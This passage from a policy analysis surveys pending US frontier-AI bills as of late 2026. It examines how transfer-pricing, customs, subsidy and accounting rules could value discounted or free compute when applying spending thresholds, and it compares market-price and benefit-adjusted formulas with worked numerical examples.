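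Anthropic's public response dealt mainly with other criticism. A spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The company then told lawmakers that the provisions overriding state laws were not precise enough and that it would rewrite them, though this change would not address Sacks's criticism.

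### What happens when this Congress ends

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Kill Switch Act appears to have made no progress since Lieu introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and also referred to the Science Committee. The Great American AI Act remains a discussion draft, and neither ARI's framework nor Anthropic's draft is a bill before Congress.

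The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it under a new number. Little time remains, and Congress also has to agree on government funding, which runs out after 11 December, as The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports.

The FRONTIER Act may have the best chance of returning. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The reported changes include more incident reporting and new audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

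Her version would also override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers, and its official summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If stricter state laws remain in force, a developer may have to apply two definitions of "large" at once. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in development spending over three years would be a large frontier developer in all three states but not under the July bill's federal thresholds.

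## How tax, customs and subsidy law price dealings below market

The FRONTIER Act and ARI's framework both count what a developer spends, but neither has a rule for compute that the developer gets cheaply or for free. Other areas of law have rules for pricing dealings like these. Tax authorities value sales between companies in the same group, customs officers check the prices that companies charge their own subsidiaries, and trade investigators work out how much a cheap government service is worth to the company that uses it. Accountants have to record all of these dealings. None of these rules were written for AI developers, so they apply to GPU-hours only by analogy.

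### Tax: the price strangers would have agreed

A group of companies can cut its tax bill by selling things cheaply to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Tax authorities can then replace the group's price with the arm's-length price, the price unconnected parties would have agreed. The OECD (2022) calls this approach the international consensus for valuing cross-border dealings between associated companies.

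Before looking for a price, the tax authority has to establish what the companies actually did. If their conduct doesn't match their contract, the authority generally goes by the conduct. There can be a dealing even without a contract. In one example in the *Transfer Pricing Guidelines* (OECD, 2022), a parent pays an outside supplier for services its subsidiaries use and never charges the subsidiaries. The tax authority should still treat this as a dealing between the parent and its subsidiaries. A parent that pays its laboratory's cloud bill would be in much the same position.

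Suppose a group's data-centre company supplies its sister laboratory with 50 million GPU-hours at $0.50 each, or $25 million in total. The tax authority could check this price in two ways:

- **Comparable price.** The data-centre company also rents the same chips to an unconnected customer for $2.60 an hour. The terms are similar, except that the customer's price includes technical support worth $0.20. Without the support, the price is $2.40 an hour, so the laboratory's computing is worth $120 million.
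- **Cost plus.** It costs the data-centre company $1.50 to supply an hour of computing, and independent operators doing similar work add 30% to their costs. The price is then $1.95 an hour, and the computing is worth $97.5 million.

Both methods are standard, but they give results on opposite sides of a $100 million threshold. The comparable price is the more direct estimate, but it becomes less reliable as the two sales differ in ways that affect the price. The cost-plus figure depends on how the company accounts for idle machines. If the $1.50 assumes that every chip is always busy, but a quarter of the hours go unused, each hour used costs $2.00. Adding the 30% markup gives $2.60 an hour, or $130 million in total.

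Comparable sales are hard to find for the largest training runs. Microsoft, for example, built a supercomputer only for OpenAI. The OECD requires adjustments for differences between sales where possible, and doesn't accept unadjusted industry average returns as proof of an arm's-length price. SB 1047 would have applied an average cloud price to every developer, without adjusting for each developer's circumstances.

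The principle also applies only between associated companies, so it doesn't affect a discount from an independent supplier. Whether it covers a minority investor depends on national law. If it does, the tax authority could examine the investment and the cloud contract together, since independent companies also consider related deals as a whole.

The OECD is revising its guidance on services within corporate groups and aims to finish by 2027, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Aims to Finalize New Intragroup Services Guidance by 2027* (2026). The draft adds many worked examples, according to EY (2026).

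### Customs: whether the relationship affected the price

Many customs duties are a percentage of the imported goods' value, which gives importers a reason to report low prices. The WTO's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VII* starts customs valuation with the price the buyer actually paid or owes. It covers goods, so it could apply to servers that a company ships to a foreign subsidiary, but not to renting GPU-hours.

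Customs officers can't reject a price just because the buyer and seller are related. Under Article 1, they accept it if the relationship didn't influence the price. An importer can show this with evidence that the seller sets prices for unrelated customers in the same way, or that the price covers all costs plus the seller's usual profit. In the earlier example, $0.50 an hour would fail the cost test, while both $2.40 and $1.95 might be acceptable, and customs officers wouldn't have to decide which of the two is the better estimate.

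Another part of Article 1 could affect deals between developers and independent investors. Customs officers must reject a price that depends on a condition they can't value, such as what the buyer charges the seller for other goods. A cloud company that gives a developer cheap computing in return for cheap use of the developer's models has a similar arrangement. After rejecting a price, officers try other valuation methods in a set order, generally starting with sales of identical goods, then similar goods, and later production cost plus profit.

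Article 8 covers things the buyer supplies to the producer free or at reduced cost, such as materials, tools and some design work. Customs officers add their value to the price of the finished goods, unless the price already includes it. For example, a cloud company might pay a developer $60 million for a custom model and also lend it computing power that costs $25 million to provide but would rent for $50 million. If customs officers treated the computing power like a tool that the buyer had made, they would add the production cost and value the model at $85 million. Using the rental price instead would bring the total to $110 million.

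The agreement also has a rule for sharing a tool's cost among several products. In its example, a producer uses a mould to fill an order for 10,000 units, and has made 4,000 and shipped 1,000. The importer may ask to spread the mould's cost over the 1,000, 4,000 or 10,000 units. If the mould cost $40,000, the addition is $40, $10 or $4 a unit, respectively. This flexibility does little harm when the importer eventually pays duty on the whole cost. It would matter much more under a per-model AI threshold, because a developer could spread research costs over enough models to keep each one below the threshold.

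When the other methods fail, Article 7 bars customs officers from using minimum values, fictitious values or a rule that always picks the higher of two prices. A law that valued all computing at the published cloud price, even when a developer had honestly paid less, would conflict with the general approach of customs law.

### Subsidy law: whether the government charged enough

A country can impose an extra import duty, called a countervailing duty, to offset another government's subsidy. To set the duty, investigators measure how much the subsidy benefited the recipient, so the government's own cost doesn't determine the amount. Under Article 14 of the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, a government service confers a benefit if the government provides it for "less than adequate remuneration". Investigators judge this against market conditions in the country where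 the service is provided, including price, quality and availability.

US investigators have three ways to find a comparison price under *Provision of goods or services* in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations. They normally start with actual market transactions in the country and consider the quantities sold. If there is no usable price, they look for a world price that buyers in the country could get. If neither price is available, they assess whether the government's price follows market principles, which can include covering its costs. If a public supercomputer charges $0.40 for an hour that costs $2.40 on the private market, a developer using 10 million hours receives a benefit of $20 million.

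This comparison fails if the government has already pushed down private prices. In a WTO dispute over Canadian timber, the United States argued that when a government dominates a market, private sellers may have to match its prices, which makes a comparison with private prices circular. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed in 2004 that investigators could then use a different benchmark, such as world prices or an estimate based on production costs. But they must first show that private prices are distorted, and showing that the government is a significant supplier isn't enough.

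Suppose a state cloud sells most of a country's GPU-hours at $1.00 each, and private companies charge $1.10 to compete. The benefit is 10 cents an hour measured against their price, but $1.50 measured against a world market price of $2.50. The Appellate Body also required the benchmark to reflect conditions in the country, including any natural advantages. If abundant hydropower makes a GPU-hour 10 cents cheaper there, the benchmark falls to $2.40 and the benefit to $1.40.

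Zheng (2015) criticises US practice for assuming a perfect or nearly perfect market, undistorted by the government action under investigation. The criticism seems especially relevant to AI computing, because governments subsidise data centres and restrict chip exports, and a few companies supply much of the capacity. Investigators who reject every price that these policies affect may have no price left to use as a benchmark.

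Some state vouchers would also fall outside subsidy law, because it applies only to subsidies for particular companies, industries or groups of them. A voucher that goes automatically to every company below a certain number of employees may not be covered, even if a developer spends it on training. An AI law could use subsidy law's method for calculating the benefit without adopting this limit. Subsidy law does not cover private investors' credits unless a government directs the investor to provide them.

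### Accounting: disclosure before valuation

Accounting rules mainly require companies to disclose dealings with connected parties. Under the international standard IAS 24, a company must report these dealings even if nobody charged a price. It can describe the terms as arm's-length only if it can support the claim.

Related parties include investors with significant influence, which accountants usually presume when an investor holds 20% or more of the votes. A supplier doesn't become a related party just because the company depends on it. A cloud company's small non-voting stake in a developer would probably not by itself require this disclosure, however much computing the developer buys from that company.

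Another standard, IFRS 13, defines fair value as roughly the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale between market participants. It gives priority to quoted prices for identical items and relies on a company's own estimates only when better evidence isn't available. Quoted prices for an H100-hour are easy to find, but the value of a year's exclusive use of a supercomputer would depend largely on estimates.

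Companies normally record computing from an independent supplier at the agreed price, after any discount. If a developer issues shares in return for computing credits, however, it generally records the computing at fair value. It might then record credits with a face value of $100 million at $70 million, if the same hours would cost that much elsewhere.

International accounting standards also give companies a choice in how they present many government grants. A developer with a $100 million computing bill might use a state voucher to pay $40 million of it. It could report an expense of $100 million and grant income of $40 million, or deduct the grant and report an expense of $60 million. If an AI law referred only to "expenses in the audited accounts", the developer's total would depend on this choice.

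The table shows how each set of rules would probably treat the four kinds of dealing if it applied to computing.

| Dealing | Tax | Customs | Subsidy law | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor credits | Reprices them if the companies are associated | Rejects a price tied to a condition that nobody can value | Ignores them unless a government directs the investor | Uses fair value if the developer issues shares for them |
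| Volume discount | Accepts it if strangers would agree to it | Accepts the normal price for that quantity | Compares prices for similar quantities, if a government is the seller | Records the discounted price |
| Parent's data centre | Uses an arm's-length price if separate companies are involved | Checks whether the relationship affected the price | Ignores it if the parent is private | Requires disclosure in the subsidiary's accounts, but removes it from the group's |
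| State voucher | Makes no adjustment | Probably counts it as payment, since payment need not be in money | Counts the benefit if the scheme favours particular companies or industries | Allows the bill to appear before or after the grant |

### When a discount is the true price

All four sets of rules can accept an ordinary volume discount as part of the true price. The customs agreement is the most explicit. In one example, customs officers have to value 10 units, but the only comparable sale was of 500 units at a quantity discount. They use the price for 10 units on the seller's price list, provided that the list is genuine.

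Suppliers have good commercial reasons to discount large purchase commitments, which reduce the risk that chips will stand idle. One large contract also costs less to manage than thousands of small ones. If an unconnected customer could get the same rate for the same commitment, the supplier isn't giving the developer a hidden benefit.

Only the part of the discount that takes the price below what a large unconnected customer would pay is hidden support. Suppose the published price is $3.00 an hour, a large unconnected customer pays $1.90, and a developer pays its investor $1.50. The investor's support is worth $0.40 an hour, or $20 million over 50 million hours. Measuring from the published price would give $1.50 an hour, or $75 million.

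The $1.90 is hard to find because contracts are confidential and there may be no unconnected customer of the same size. Older customs notes from the World Customs Organization (WCO) let officials disregard special discounts available only to exclusive agents. Lawmakers could similarly ask whether a supplier would offer its AI discount to another customer on the same terms.

A true price can still be a poor measure of a developer's size. One developer might use 40 million hours of computing at $2.60 each and spend $104 million, while another uses 50 million hours at $1.90 and spends $95 million. The second does more computing but falls below a $100 million threshold because it gets the normal discount for a larger order. If lawmakers want the threshold to track the scale of training, they should ignore the discount even though it is genuine.

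### Two ways to draft the threshold

A law could value all computing at market prices, or it could start with actual spending and add the value of any benefits. The laws discussed here don't make this comparison for AI, so the following is an argument from how they work. The two totals are:

market-price total = GPU-hours used × reference price

benefit-adjusted total = actual spending + value of benefits received

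The benefit is the difference between what the developer paid and what an unconnected buyer in its position would have paid. The two formulas give the same result if that buyer would pay the reference price and the developer uses every hour it buys and never overpays. The choice of formula therefore matters mainly when there are volume discounts, overpayments or unused hours.

In the table, each developer uses 50 million GPU-hours. The reference price is $3.00 an hour, and a large unconnected buyer would pay $1.90.

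| Source of the computing | Actual spending | Benefit | Spending plus benefit | Market-price total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volume discount | $95 million | $0 | $95 million | $150 million |
| Free credits from an investor | $0 | $95 million | $95 million | $150 million |
| Parent's data centre, at $0.50 an hour | $25 million | $70 million | $95 million | $150 million |
| State voucher for 40% of the bill | $57 million | $38 million | $95 million | $150 million |
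| Volume discount, with another 10 million hours bought but unused | $114 million | $0 | $114 million | $150 million |

Both rules stop a developer from avoiding the threshold by changing who pays. At $100 million, the market-price rule covers all five developers, while the benefit rule covers only the one that wasted computing. Lawmakers could reduce this difference by choosing a lower reference price or a higher threshold for the market-price rule. They need to choose the price and the threshold together, since the same computing costs $150 million at one price and $95 million at the other.

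The market-price rule takes much less work to apply. A developer needs to record which chips it used and for how many hours, then multiply the hours by a published price. The regulator has to maintain the price list, including prices for chips that nobody rents out, and check the hours. It doesn't need to see investment agreements or decide which discounts are normal.

The regulator would still have to choose how to average prices. One option comes from customs law, where officers working backwards from resale prices use the price at which the most units sold. In the agreement's example, buyers take 65 units at a price of 100, 55 at 95 and 80 at 90, so the figure is 90, whereas the simple average of the three prices would be 95. Applied to computing, this method would probably yield the bulk rate that large developers pay, but the regulator would need confidential sales data to find it.

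The main drawback of the market-price rule is that it overstates what large buyers and owners of data centres pay. Customs law avoids similar overstatements because importers pay duty on the value of their goods, so an inflated value would raise what they owe. An AI threshold only decides whether certain obligations apply, so an error of 20% or 30% doesn't affect a developer far above or below the line. The inaccuracy is therefore easier to defend in an AI threshold, as long as fines don't also depend on the figure.

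The benefit rule shows a developer's resources more accurately, but it takes more work for both the developer and the regulator. The developer has to identify its benefits, find comparable contracts and explain its estimates. The regulator needs access to those contracts, staff who can value them and a way to protect commercial secrets. The regulator also has to prevent double counting. If credits already count as spending because the developer issued shares for them, their value shouldn't count again as a benefit. The same applies to a parent's data centre if the law already includes the parent's spending.

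The OECD's *Statement of the arm's length principle* (2022) calls for balancing reliable comparisons against the burden on taxpayers and authorities. On that basis, the market-price rule is better for a threshold that measures only computing. The benefit rule is easier to justify under a law such as the FRONTIER Act, which already counts all AI development spending. Even there, lawmakers could value the computing at market prices and count salaries, data and other costs at what the developer paid. The benefit rule is worth the extra work only if they want the total to reflect the prices large buyers pay.

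A regulator would need a detailed valuation only for developers close to the threshold. In the earlier FRONTIER Act example, a developer with $300 million of other spending received free computing with a market price of $1.2 billion. Under a benefit rule, the computing would need to be worth only $700 million for the developer to pass the $1 billion threshold, so the regulator could reduce its estimate by more than 40% without changing the result.

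Some disputes would still take a long time. Subsidy investigations must normally end within a year, and within 18 months at most, but appeals can last much longer. A NAFTA panel (2024) was still reviewing timber benchmarks in a later Canadian case 20 years after the Appellate Body's ruling. Even 18 months is half of the FRONTIER Act's spending window, and a developer could train and release several models in that time.

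Trade law has ways to deal with secrecy and delay. In a subsidy investigation, a company that submits confidential evidence normally has to provide a public summary. If it withholds necessary information, investigators can decide the case on the "facts available". Customs law lets an importer collect its goods before the valuation is final if it provides a financial guarantee. An AI law could similarly let a developer continue training during a dispute if it meets the heavier duties until the regulator decides.
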